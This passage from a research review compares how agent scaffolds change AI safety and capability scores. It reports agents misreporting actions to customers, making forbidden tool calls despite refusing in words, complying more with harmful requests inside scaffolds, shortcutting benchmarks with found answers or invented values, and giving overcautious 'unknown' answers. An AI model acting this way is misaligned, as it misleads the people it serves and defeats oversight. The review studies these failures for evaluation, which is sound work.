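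Gringras also asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the open-ended form gave higher safety scores: 85% against 79% on TruthfulQA, 99% against 94% on BBQ and 53% against 34% on sycophancy. The problem in map-reduce may come from mixing the two forms, since workers answer open-ended questions and the final call has to turn their answers into a choice of option. The comparison of formats is weakened by a difference in scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

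### Effects that remain when the question stays whole

The critic scaffold never removed the options, and its average effect was under one point, but it had a large effect on BBQ. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. A critic that looks for bias apparently makes models choose "unknown" even when the passage answers the question. Under BBQ's scoring, this is a loss of safety, though many readers would call it excessive caution.

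Gringras then kept the number of calls at four and changed only how strictly the prompts told the model to look for bias. Going from the mildest to the strictest wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 1 to 23 points. Stricter instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by 1 to 12 points. The models had the whole question throughout these tests, so the scaffold's wording did change how they answered.

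An average sycophancy score can mislead someone who deploys a single model. In map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4, but the average over five models moved by less than half a percentage point. Opus's sub-questions often repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 19% of those cases and in 46% of the others. The two groups contain different questions, so the repetition may not have caused the difference. Gringras did not rerun this benchmark with the options restored.

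Scoring errors can be as large as any of these effects. In a side test of agent frameworks, a program that looked for a single capital letter counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. This error contributed to a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after a correction. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords. Compared with a judge model that read the whole reply, that method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

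### Banking rules in five scaffolds

Gringras's models only answered questions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether agents follow rules when they act. The agents work in a simulated bank whose 40-section manual paraphrases European law on credit, payments and money laundering. They can refund a fee, hold a transfer or cancel a loan, and the simulation never blocks a forbidden action. A case counts as correct if the agent takes every required action and no forbidden ones.

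Huyut ran four open-weight models in five scaffolds on 156 cases. In the first scaffold, the bank's software looks up all the facts and the model makes one decision from the file. The second is an ordinary tool loop with the whole manual in the prompt. The other three are variations on that loop. In one, the agent must search for the relevant part of the manual. In another, the prompt includes 80 harmless entries of customer history. In the last, a second copy of the model reviews each action and message before it goes ahead. The table gives the percentage of correct cases.

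| | Case file | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The averages in the bottom row are within 5 points of each other, but Qwen's score varies by 11.5 points across scaffolds. Qwen scored highest of the four models with the reviewer and lowest when it had to search the manual. The drop between those two scores is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

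The changes in ranking are less certain. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Qwen by 12 cases when the agents had to search, but Qwen led by only one case with the reviewer. Huyut's test of whether scaffolds affect the models differently gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the test treats the 156 cases as independent when they are 39 situations in four versions each. The ranking might well change with the scaffold, but this experiment does not establish that.

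Some of the rule-breaking can be traced to the text the scaffold gave the model. In 111 of the 624 search runs, the agent never found a relevant section of the manual, and it broke a rule in 17.1% of these. When it did find one, the rate was 10.3%, close to the 9.6% for the tool loop with the full manual. Cases that are hard to search for may also be hard in other ways, so the failed searches may not explain the whole difference.

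Other violations came from the models' limited abilities. Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the agents handled these cases correctly only 67% to 71% of the time, whichever scaffold they used. A common mistake was processing a withdrawal that the rules did not allow. The reviewer cut overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals, but it did not help with loan withdrawals, presumably because it is a copy of the same model and miscounts the days in the same way. Compliance scores therefore partly measure capability, since a model that cannot count days will break such a rule even when it is trying to follow it.

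Huyut scored the actions the agents carried out. In 26% of the cases with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. A scorer that read only the messages would have recorded these cases as correct refusals. This happened most often in the case-file scaffold, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. Sometimes the model identified the wrong date only while writing the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal.

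### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

A model may refuse a harmful request in chat and still carry it out when it has tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved eight open-weight models from chat to tool use one step at a time. Describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusals. Refusals fell in all eight models once the relevant tools were visible, even though the prompt still told them to answer in words. They fell again in every model when the prompt told it to act.

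The stepwise design separates the effect of the agent's instructions from that of the tools, but the scoring method changed at the step that added the tools. Before that step, a judge model scored the replies, and afterwards a program checked for particular tool calls. The change in scoring could therefore explain part of the first drop, but not the second, because the last step kept the same scoring method.

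Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five older open-weight models matched requests in chat and with tools. Depending on the model, between a tenth and a half of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. This measure can only detect changes for the worse, because it leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat. Across all harmful requests, three of the five models made unsafe calls on a smaller share than they had failed to refuse in chat. Some of these models seldom called a tool at all, so the smaller share does not show that they are safer with tools. The requests also differed in wording, because the versions with tools named the tools to use.

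The two kinds of behaviour can even differ within one run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models and found cases in all of them where the agent refused in its final message but had already made the forbidden call.

Whether a scaffold weakens refusal depends on both the scaffold and the model. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent the same harmful requests to four GPT models, with and without five scaffolds built for scientific work. When the requests were undisguised, some models in some scaffolds complied far more often than they did without a scaffold. One scaffold never increased compliance, and the newest model complied no more often in any scaffold than without one. Lee and colleagues did not remove parts of the scaffolds one at a time, so it is unknown which part increased compliance.

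One possible cause is that the request gets lost among the results of tool calls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models working with images refused less often when they used tools, and that repeating the original request just before the final answer partly restored refusal. Similarly, giving the model the answer options again in map-reduce recovered some of the loss.

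### Safety scores and capability scores compared

Refusal rates measured in chat poorly predict how often agents refuse. Capability scores seem to carry over better from a bare model to a scaffold, although few experiments measure both. Lee and colleagues measured both, using 50 difficult science questions to test capability. Two of their scaffolds raised GPT-5.2's score by three or four questions and raised its compliance with harmful requests several times as much. The comparison is uneven because they counted a harmful request as successful if any of three attempts succeeded, which magnifies differences.

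Safety scores seem to vary between scaffolds about as much as capability scores do. Across five scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was about 6 points in the banking experiment and 8.3 points on *ShellBench*'s everyday tasks. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the difference between 6 and 8.3 points means little.

Variance shares suggest that safety results are more sensitive to the scaffold than coding results are. In Gringras's study, the model accounts for 1.5% of the variance in individual answers, the scaffold for 0.5% and the interaction between them for another 0.5%. Scaled to total 100%, these shares are roughly 60%, 20% and 20%, compared with 80%, 9% and 11% for the coding tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. But much of the scaffold effect comes from a scaffold that hides the answer options, and the benchmark on which it lowered scores most, TruthfulQA,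 is largely a test of factual knowledge.

Safety and capability can also move in opposite directions. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compared native scaffolds with OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different developers. Claude Code produced better task completion and safety than OpenClaw did. Codex improved completion but lowered safety, because GPT-5.4 took many more actions in it. Each additional action is another chance to do harm, so an agent that fails early may look safe.

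*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same work. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent can complete the twin. Across 51 pairings of model and scaffold, agents with similar success on the twins differed widely in how often they caused harm. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins but caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. The choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models, while weaker models caused harm in every scaffold. A company that switches to a stronger model therefore has more reason to repeat its safety tests in the scaffold it plans to use.

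## Separating model from scaffold in public leaderboard data

Running several models in several scaffolds is expensive, so most experiments cover only a few of each. Public leaderboards hold far more combinations, because companies and universities have submitted results to them for years. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard also publishes which of the 500 tasks each submission solved. But nobody planned these submissions as an experiment, and most models on that leaderboard appear in only one scaffold. Analysts who have tried to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's disagree widely. Some estimate that the scaffold accounts for 5% of the spread in ability between agents, and others that it matters more than the model.

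### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

Most of these analyses use item response theory, a method for scoring exams such as the SAT. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, measured on the same scale. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, only the difference between them matters:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

On a leaderboard, the agents are the test-takers and the tasks are the questions. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The table shows two invented agents on three tasks.

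| | Easy task (b = −1) | Medium task (b = 1) | Hard task (b = 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Agent with θ = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |

This scale is measured in logits. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, but it adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success on the medium task and only 7 on the easy one. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures.

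### Splitting ability into two parts

Ge and colleagues divide an agent's ability between its model and its scaffold:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

They fitted this formula to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. The fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a value of 2.61 and mini-swe-agent a value of −0.46, which add up to an ability of 2.15 for the pair. The average SWE-bench Pro task has a difficulty of 0.41 (excluding tasks that no agent solved), so the pair has an 85% chance of solving it. The average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.91, and the pair's chance of solving it is 32%.

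Because the formula gives each model and each scaffold its own value, it can also predict results for pairs that nobody has run. To test such predictions, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified the formula reached 0.930, close to the 0.949 of a version fitted to all the results. Much of this accuracy comes from differences in task difficulty, since a prediction that uses only each task's average success rate reaches 0.852.

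Ge and colleagues conclude that the two abilities add up without interacting, but their test was not sensitive enough to establish this. When they tried other ways of combining the abilities on SWE-bench Verified, taking the larger of the two predicted results almost as well as adding them (0.937 against 0.939).

Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows a more direct check because its developers ran many models in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities from those runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with their estimates from all runs. They caution that the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, one of them Terminus 2. With so few scaffolds per model, the formula is flexible enough to fit almost any results, which may explain the very high correlation. The two sets of estimates also share the Terminus 2 data. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*,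 removed this overlap by estimating the model effects without Terminus 2 runs. The correlation was still 0.95 for the 25 models that could be compared.

The estimates for scaffolds are much less reliable. Of the 72 scaffolds that Ge and colleagues analysed, 46 appear only once, and those of the 46 that ran a strong model tend to get high estimates. Claude Code ranked near the bottom, below Goose and OpenCode. All of its data came from Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Goose, Terminus 2 and two other scaffolds than in Claude Code.

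### How much of the spread belongs to each part

Bulut adds a third part to the formula. The ability of a run is

θ = μ + γ + δ,

where μ belongs to the model, γ to the scaffold and δ to the particular pair. Instead of treating each value as an unrelated number, Bulut assumes that each kind comes from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the three variances. The variance share of the model is its variance divided by the sum of all three. Bulut applied this to 166 SWE-bench Verified runs from October 2023 to September 2026, and to 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from October 2025 to May 2026.

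| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is the least trustworthy. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have run only one model. Suppose a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, and their agent's ability is 2 logits above average. The results determine the total of 2, but not how much of it comes from the model, the scaffold or the pairing. The program divides it in proportion to the variances it has estimated for the whole leaderboard, so about 1.06 goes to the model, 0.76 to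 the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. A different assumption about the variances would give a different split.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core, where models and scaffolds overlap. Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, and repeated this until every remaining model and scaffold had at least two partners. This left only 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. With so few runs, the shares are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair.

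Bulut attributes the drop in the scaffold's share, from 38% in the full data to 14% in the core, to the overlap, but the core also contains a different mix of models. The estimated scaffold variance fell from 1.19 to 0.85, while the estimated model variance tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the core would have been 30%, so the drop is due more to the higher estimated model variance than to the lower scaffold variance.

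Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives more reliable estimates because every submission uses the same evaluation framework, most agents attempt each task five times, and more than half of the models appear in at least two scaffolds. Across all runs, the intervals for the share of variance are 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the scaffold and 2% to 6% for the model-scaffold pair. Even a scaffold share of 8% matters, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47 logits, and an improvement of that size raises an agent's chance of success on a task from 50% to about 62%.

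### Whether the two parts simply add up

The pair term δ can be used to test whether ability is additive, meaning the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. If it were, the variance of δ would be zero, and the formula would fit about as well without it. Bulut fitted the formula with and without δ and compared the fits with a likelihood ratio test. If δ were unnecessary, the test statistic would usually be below 4. It was 185 in the core of SWE-bench Verified and 181 in the core of Terminal-Bench, so Bulut rejects strict additivity on both.

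This rejection is weaker evidence of interaction than it looks, because δ includes every difference between runs with the same labels. Bulut removed version numbers from scaffold names, so old and new versions count as the same scaffold. Twelve SWE-bench pairs have more than one run, and these repeat runs differ by more than measurement error can explain. Bulut acknowledges that δ combines true interaction with the effects of version changes, different numbers of attempts and chance.

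In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for interactions between model and scaffold without item response theory. They audited 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions and found nine cases where two models had run in the same two scaffolds. In six of the nine, the gap between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model, after correction for multiple tests. For example, EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4.

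The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between submissions, which can be large. EPAM submitted results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and its agent solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. EPAM's lead of 95 tasks over SWE-agent is based on the average, 263. With the lowest result, the lead would have been only 30 tasks, and the interaction would have reversed direction. Liu and colleagues also repeated the tests with the best submission for each pair, and five of the nine interactions remained significant. Some interaction therefore seems likely, but its size and even its direction can depend on which version a team submitted.

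Liu and colleagues also fitted a sum of model and scaffold effects to the results of 20 model-scaffold pairs, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. This is not strong evidence for additivity either. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 free parameters for only 20 results, so it would fit most sets of results closely.

### Predicting pairs that nobody has run

Prediction is a more practical test, because it shows how large an error someone choosing an agent could expect from an additive formula. Bulut hid a fifth of the SWE-bench runs at a time and used the formula to predict their pass rates from the rest. For the 36 hidden runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other pairs, the average error was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 19.3 points for guessing the average of all known runs.

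Most of that improvement comes from knowing the model. The estimated scaffold effects added nothing on this leaderboard, where the same model's average score in other scaffolds predicted the hidden runs slightly better than estimates that included those effects, with an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold effects helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

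Bulut also tried a cruder rule, which adds the model's average pass rate to the scaffold's and subtracts the overall average. Its predictions were off by 13.7 points on SWE-bench Verified. A likely reason is that a scaffold tested mostly with strong models has a high average, so the rule counts the models' strength twice. Item response theory avoids this by estimating the model and scaffold effects together.

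These errors are small enough for a rough forecast but too large for choosing between closely matched options. Simulations suggest that the pair term is the main limit on accuracy. Bulut generated 160 artificial leaderboards with known abilities and found an average error of about 5 points when the pair term had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. Running a larger share of the possible pairs reduced the error, while adding tasks made little difference.

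An agent's own results on a few well-chosen tasks can improve the forecast. After each attempt, an adaptive test picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the agent's ability, because a task that is far too easy or too hard adds little information. With 25 such tasks, Bulut estimated the full pass rate to within 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks. Ge and colleagues start such a test from the sum of the model and scaffold abilities, which is already about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks.

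### Analyses that give the scaffold more or less weight

Shi and colleagues at least partly avoided the problem of missing overlap in their Harbor evaluation by running every model both in Terminus 2 and in its developer's native scaffold. They fitted the scores with a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each of the 54 benchmarks its own baseline. The best and worst of the eight models differ by 0.451 on the score scale, 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst of the four scaffolds.

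That ratio depends on the choice of models. Shi and colleagues deliberately included models of different capability, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. The four scaffolds are all working products or established research tools. Each native scaffold ran only its own company's models, so we can't tell from these data how Claude would have done in Codex. A range across eight models will also tend to be wider than a range across four scaffolds, even if models and scaffolds typically have equal effects.

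Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They first predicted each score, converted to logits, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. Together, these explained 52% of the variance, adjusted for the number of variables. Adding a separate effect for each scaffold then improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

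This analysis compares models and scaffolds at the same price, which removes some of the difference between models. Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so an agent's price is a good clue to which model it runs. The comparison may suit a company with a fixed budget, but it does not measure how much models differ in ability.

The regression also gives scaffolds an advantage over models. Most of HAL's specialised scaffolds run on a single benchmark, so their effects can fit the results of that benchmark. Each model has one effect for all eight benchmarks, even if it is good at science and bad at web browsing. This difference in flexibility may account for part of the extra variance that scaffolds explain.

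Gundlach and colleagues report that, in the strongest cases, switching scaffolds can make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach. They compare curves showing the best accuracy each scaffold reaches at each cost. The points on the two curves can come from different models, so the result does not mean that one model became 100 times cheaper.

Hardy and colleagues also analysed HAL data, using a method close to Bulut's. In their combined analysis of nine benchmarks, the model variance was about as likely to be smaller than the scaffold variance as larger. However, they estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. A scaffold can therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others without changing the overall pass rate.

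### When rankings survive a change of scaffold

Someone who only wants to know which agent is better may not need exact scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) asked whether a small selection of tasks can predict the results of a full benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffolds changed, but predicted rankings remained accurate. An evaluator could cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still rank new agents well by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved.

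Ndzomga's result concerns whether a subset of the tasks ranks agents in the same order as the full set. It does not imply that models keep their order in another scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues found that when HAL's models were run on GAIA in two scaffolds, a pair of models kept its order only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Hardy and colleagues separate these two questions by measuring reliability, the share (from 0 to 1) of the variance in measured standing that reflects the thing being ranked. For whole agents, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine HAL benchmarks. For models, it ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.84. HAL's results can therefore rank the tested agents very reliably but give little information about how their models would rank in a new scaffold.

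More tasks would not fix this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_pair/n),

where V stands for variance and n is the number of scaffolds in which each model runs. Additional tasks leave V_pair unchanged, while additional scaffolds shrink its effect. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of HAL's model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds.

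Testing on more kinds of task can make a ranking more reliable when adding tasks of the same kind cannot. Hardy and colleagues project that, for a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Why the shares conflict

In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench, the model accounts for about 11 times as much variance as the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found 7.8 times as much variance across scaffolds as across models in the experiment with three nearly equal models in three scaffolds. Both results can be right, because the share of variance due to each factor depends on how different the models are as well as on what the scaffolds do.

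Suppose three scaffolds change every model's pass rate by −5, 0 and +5 percentage points, with no interaction. The table applies them to two sets of models, one made up of close rivals and the other resembling a leaderboard that has collected results for three years.

| | Close rivals | Three years of models |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rates of the models | 57%, 58%, 59% | 33%, 58%, 83% |
| Variance between models | 0.7 | 416.7 |
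| Variance between scaffolds | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Scaffold's share | 96% | 4% |

In both columns, moving from the worst scaffold to the best adds 10 points. The columns differ only in their models, but the scaffold's share falls from 96% in one to 4% in the other.

Real leaderboards span at least as wide a range as the right-hand column. The runs in Bulut's SWE-bench data solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. Ge and colleagues estimate a gap of 8.7 logits between the weakest model, GPT-3.5, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

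The same reversal appears if Bulut's own Terminal-Bench estimates are applied to models of similar ability. The estimated variances are 2.40 for the model, 0.22 for the scaffold and 0.10 for the pair. If a buyer considers only models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits (about 5 percentage points on an evenly matched task), the model variance falls to 0.04 while the other two are assumed to stay the same. The shares then become 11% for the model, 61% for the scaffold and 28% for the pair. By the formula from Hardy and colleagues, the reliability of a model ranking based on one scaffold and unlimited tasks falls from 0.96 to 0.29.

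The experiment's three models gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the weakest scaffold to the strongest, which is not unusually large. Among the SWE-bench Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues audited, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run in nine scaffolds, it was 29.8. Some of that gap comes from version changes and from having more scaffolds to choose from. Even so, the leaderboard with the smaller scaffold share has scaffold effects at least as large as the experiment's in percentage points.

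The ratio of 7.8 also differs slightly from Bulut's shares because it includes the interaction in both the numerator and the denominator. The same formula gives (0.22 + 0.10)/(2.40 + 0.10), or 0.13, for the Terminal-Bench estimates and 2.3 for the imagined buyer. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove that this ratio exceeds 1 only when the scaffold's separate effect is larger than the model's, so the interaction cannot change whether the ratio is above 1. When they ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

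Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with research like that of Ge and colleagues if scaffold abilities consistently varied less than model abilities. Bulut's results show this pattern. But the thesis applies only to models of comparable ability, and a leaderboard that runs from 2023 to 2026 mostly compares models of unequal ability. A fairer test would apply Bulut's method to rival models released within a few months of each other, with enough scaffolds to estimate the effects.

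Even then, almost any scaffold effect would account for most of the variance among closely matched models. A buyer cares more about whether the effect is 2 points or 20, which can't be determined from a variance share alone.

Closely ranked agents at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard differ little in performance. When Liu and colleagues collected their data in July 2026, the two leading agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks distinguished them. Liu and colleagues compared each of the top thirty agents with the one directly below it, using a test that counts only the tasks on which the two differ. None of the 29 comparisons was statistically significant. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of agents, 14 of 23 comparisons were significant.

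### What submitted results cannot settle

All these analyses take the choice of model and scaffold as given, but the teams made that choice for reasons that also affect the score. A team may build a scaffold around the strengths of one model and submit only that pair. If the result is good, the formula has to attribute it to the model, the scaffold or the pair, and the submission doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved with another model. Liu and colleagues and Bulut both give this as the reason their estimates are not causal.

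Teams also have little reason to submit a model and scaffold that work badly together. If the worst matches are missing, leaderboard data will make models and scaffolds look more interchangeable than they are. The prediction errors have the same limitation, because Bulut could check predictions only for submitted pairs. Ge and colleagues expect another problem as developers train more models for particular scaffolds, because the model's and scaffold's abilities may then no longer combine additively.

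Missing information makes the separation harder still. Of Bulut's 166 SWE-bench runs, 34 do not disclose the model and 23 use several models. Bulut treated each undisclosed model as a new one and each combination of models as a single model. If an undisclosed model also appears elsewhere on the leaderboard, the data contain an overlap that nobody can use. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name in only 61 of the 134 submissions they audited, and some of those names were different spellings of the same model.

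Scaffolds also change between versions, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues found five model-scaffold pairs that had been submitted more than once, with scores that differed by a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. Rerunning an unchanged agent usually moves its score by only a point or two, so many of these submissions probably involved a changed scaffold or different settings. The leaderboard does not record how many attempts each agent made or how long its developers spent tuning it.

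Published results contain errors that can distort the shares. Bulut checked the 41 runs that included a pass rate and found two where it did not match the task records. One of these, a Gemini 3 Pro run, had a listed pass rate of 69.6% but no solved tasks in its records. Keeping the two runs would have raised the estimated pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67 and made interactions look several times more important. Bulut could not check the other 127 runs this way because they had no listed pass rate.

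A leaderboard could remove much of the uncertainty by planning some of its runs. Bulut recommends running every new model in one reference scaffold (39 of the SWE-bench runs already use mini-swe-agent this way) and running a few strong models in every new scaffold. Repeating runs and recording versions would help separate a real interaction between model and scaffold from chance and from changes not shown in the labels.

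## What agents' logs show that scores do not

Better-planned leaderboard runs would show more precisely how much scaffolds matter, but not why an agent succeeds in one scaffold and fails in another. Evaluators look for the reasons in the agents' logs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, far more than people can read, so evaluators use language models to read most of them.

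### How a language model reads logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people first read a sample of the logs. In its example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. A few logs showed agents declining steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others, because models word refusals in many ways. The next step is to write a rubric, a procedure for deciding whether a log contains a given behaviour, and have a language model apply it to every log. People then check a sample of the model's decisions.

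Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used a judge model with a rubric to find faulty tasks in TAU-bench's airline domain. The judge looks at a failed attempt and stops if the agent broke the company policy or ignored the customer's request. Otherwise it checks whether the answer key conflicts with the policy or the database, or whether the instructions have more than one reasonable reading. It flags the task if one of these problems best explains the failure.

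The researchers also checked the 50 tasks by hand and judged 25 of them faulty. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The table shows the precision and recall of other reviews, calculated as if the researchers' list of 25 were correct.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also judged faulty by hand | Precision | Recall |
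|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |
| A team at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. An evaluator who removed every task GPT-5 flagged would lose 12 of the 25 sound ones. The recall figures may also be too high, because the researchers started their own check from automated flags. The human standard is not exact either, since the two teams disagreed on nine tasks.

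Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all of five attempts) of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. That low average is consistent with the tasks being broken, but the researchers had partly looked for faults among tasks that agents rarely solved.

Logs can also distinguish agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often agents gave in on 13 valid tasks where the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

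### What HAL's developers found in 1,634 logs

HAL's developers had GPT-5 apply rubrics to 1,634 logs from 36 model-scaffold pairs. The logs came from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results).

They checked the judge's flags by hand for one rubric each on AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and TAU-bench. Precision was 87% for violated instructions on AssistantBench (49 flags), 100% for verification on CORE-Bench (31) and 94% for violated instructions on TAU-bench (36). They reported no precision for SciCode. They did not measure recall, because finding missed cases would have meant reading many long, unflagged logs.

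Some agents found the answers instead of working them out. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv. In two of the three examples the developers describe, the agent carried on with the task without using the answer. On CORE-Bench, an agent running o4-mini read a chart's axis label in the source code instead of running the code. Another, running DeepSeek V3, hit errors and typed invented values into the script.

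The next table shows how often runs were flagged for three kinds of trouble. Each cell gives the percentage of failed runs that were flagged, then the percentage of successful runs that were. On SciCode, a run counts as successful if the agent solved any part of the problem, because full solutions were very rare.

| | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 67.0 / 44.7 | 10.5 / 0 | 62.8 / 28.1 |
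| Made an error with a tool | 32.1 / 24.5 | 97.7 / 100 | 89.7 / 83.9 |
| Met a fault in the environment | 56.4 / 2.3 | 43.8 / 28.0 | 40.3 / 10.6 |

On two benchmarks, agents violated instructions in over 60% of failed runs, but also in 45% and 28% of successful ones. On SciCode, almost every run, successful or not, contained a tool error.

The developers estimate that roughly 40% of failed tasks involved environment faults, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. The share was higher on AssistantBench, at 56%, partly because the judge there flags any run that ends without an answer, unless the agent had kept repeating the same failed step or had reached the step limit. Such a run can hardly succeed, so this rule largely explains why faults are flagged much more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

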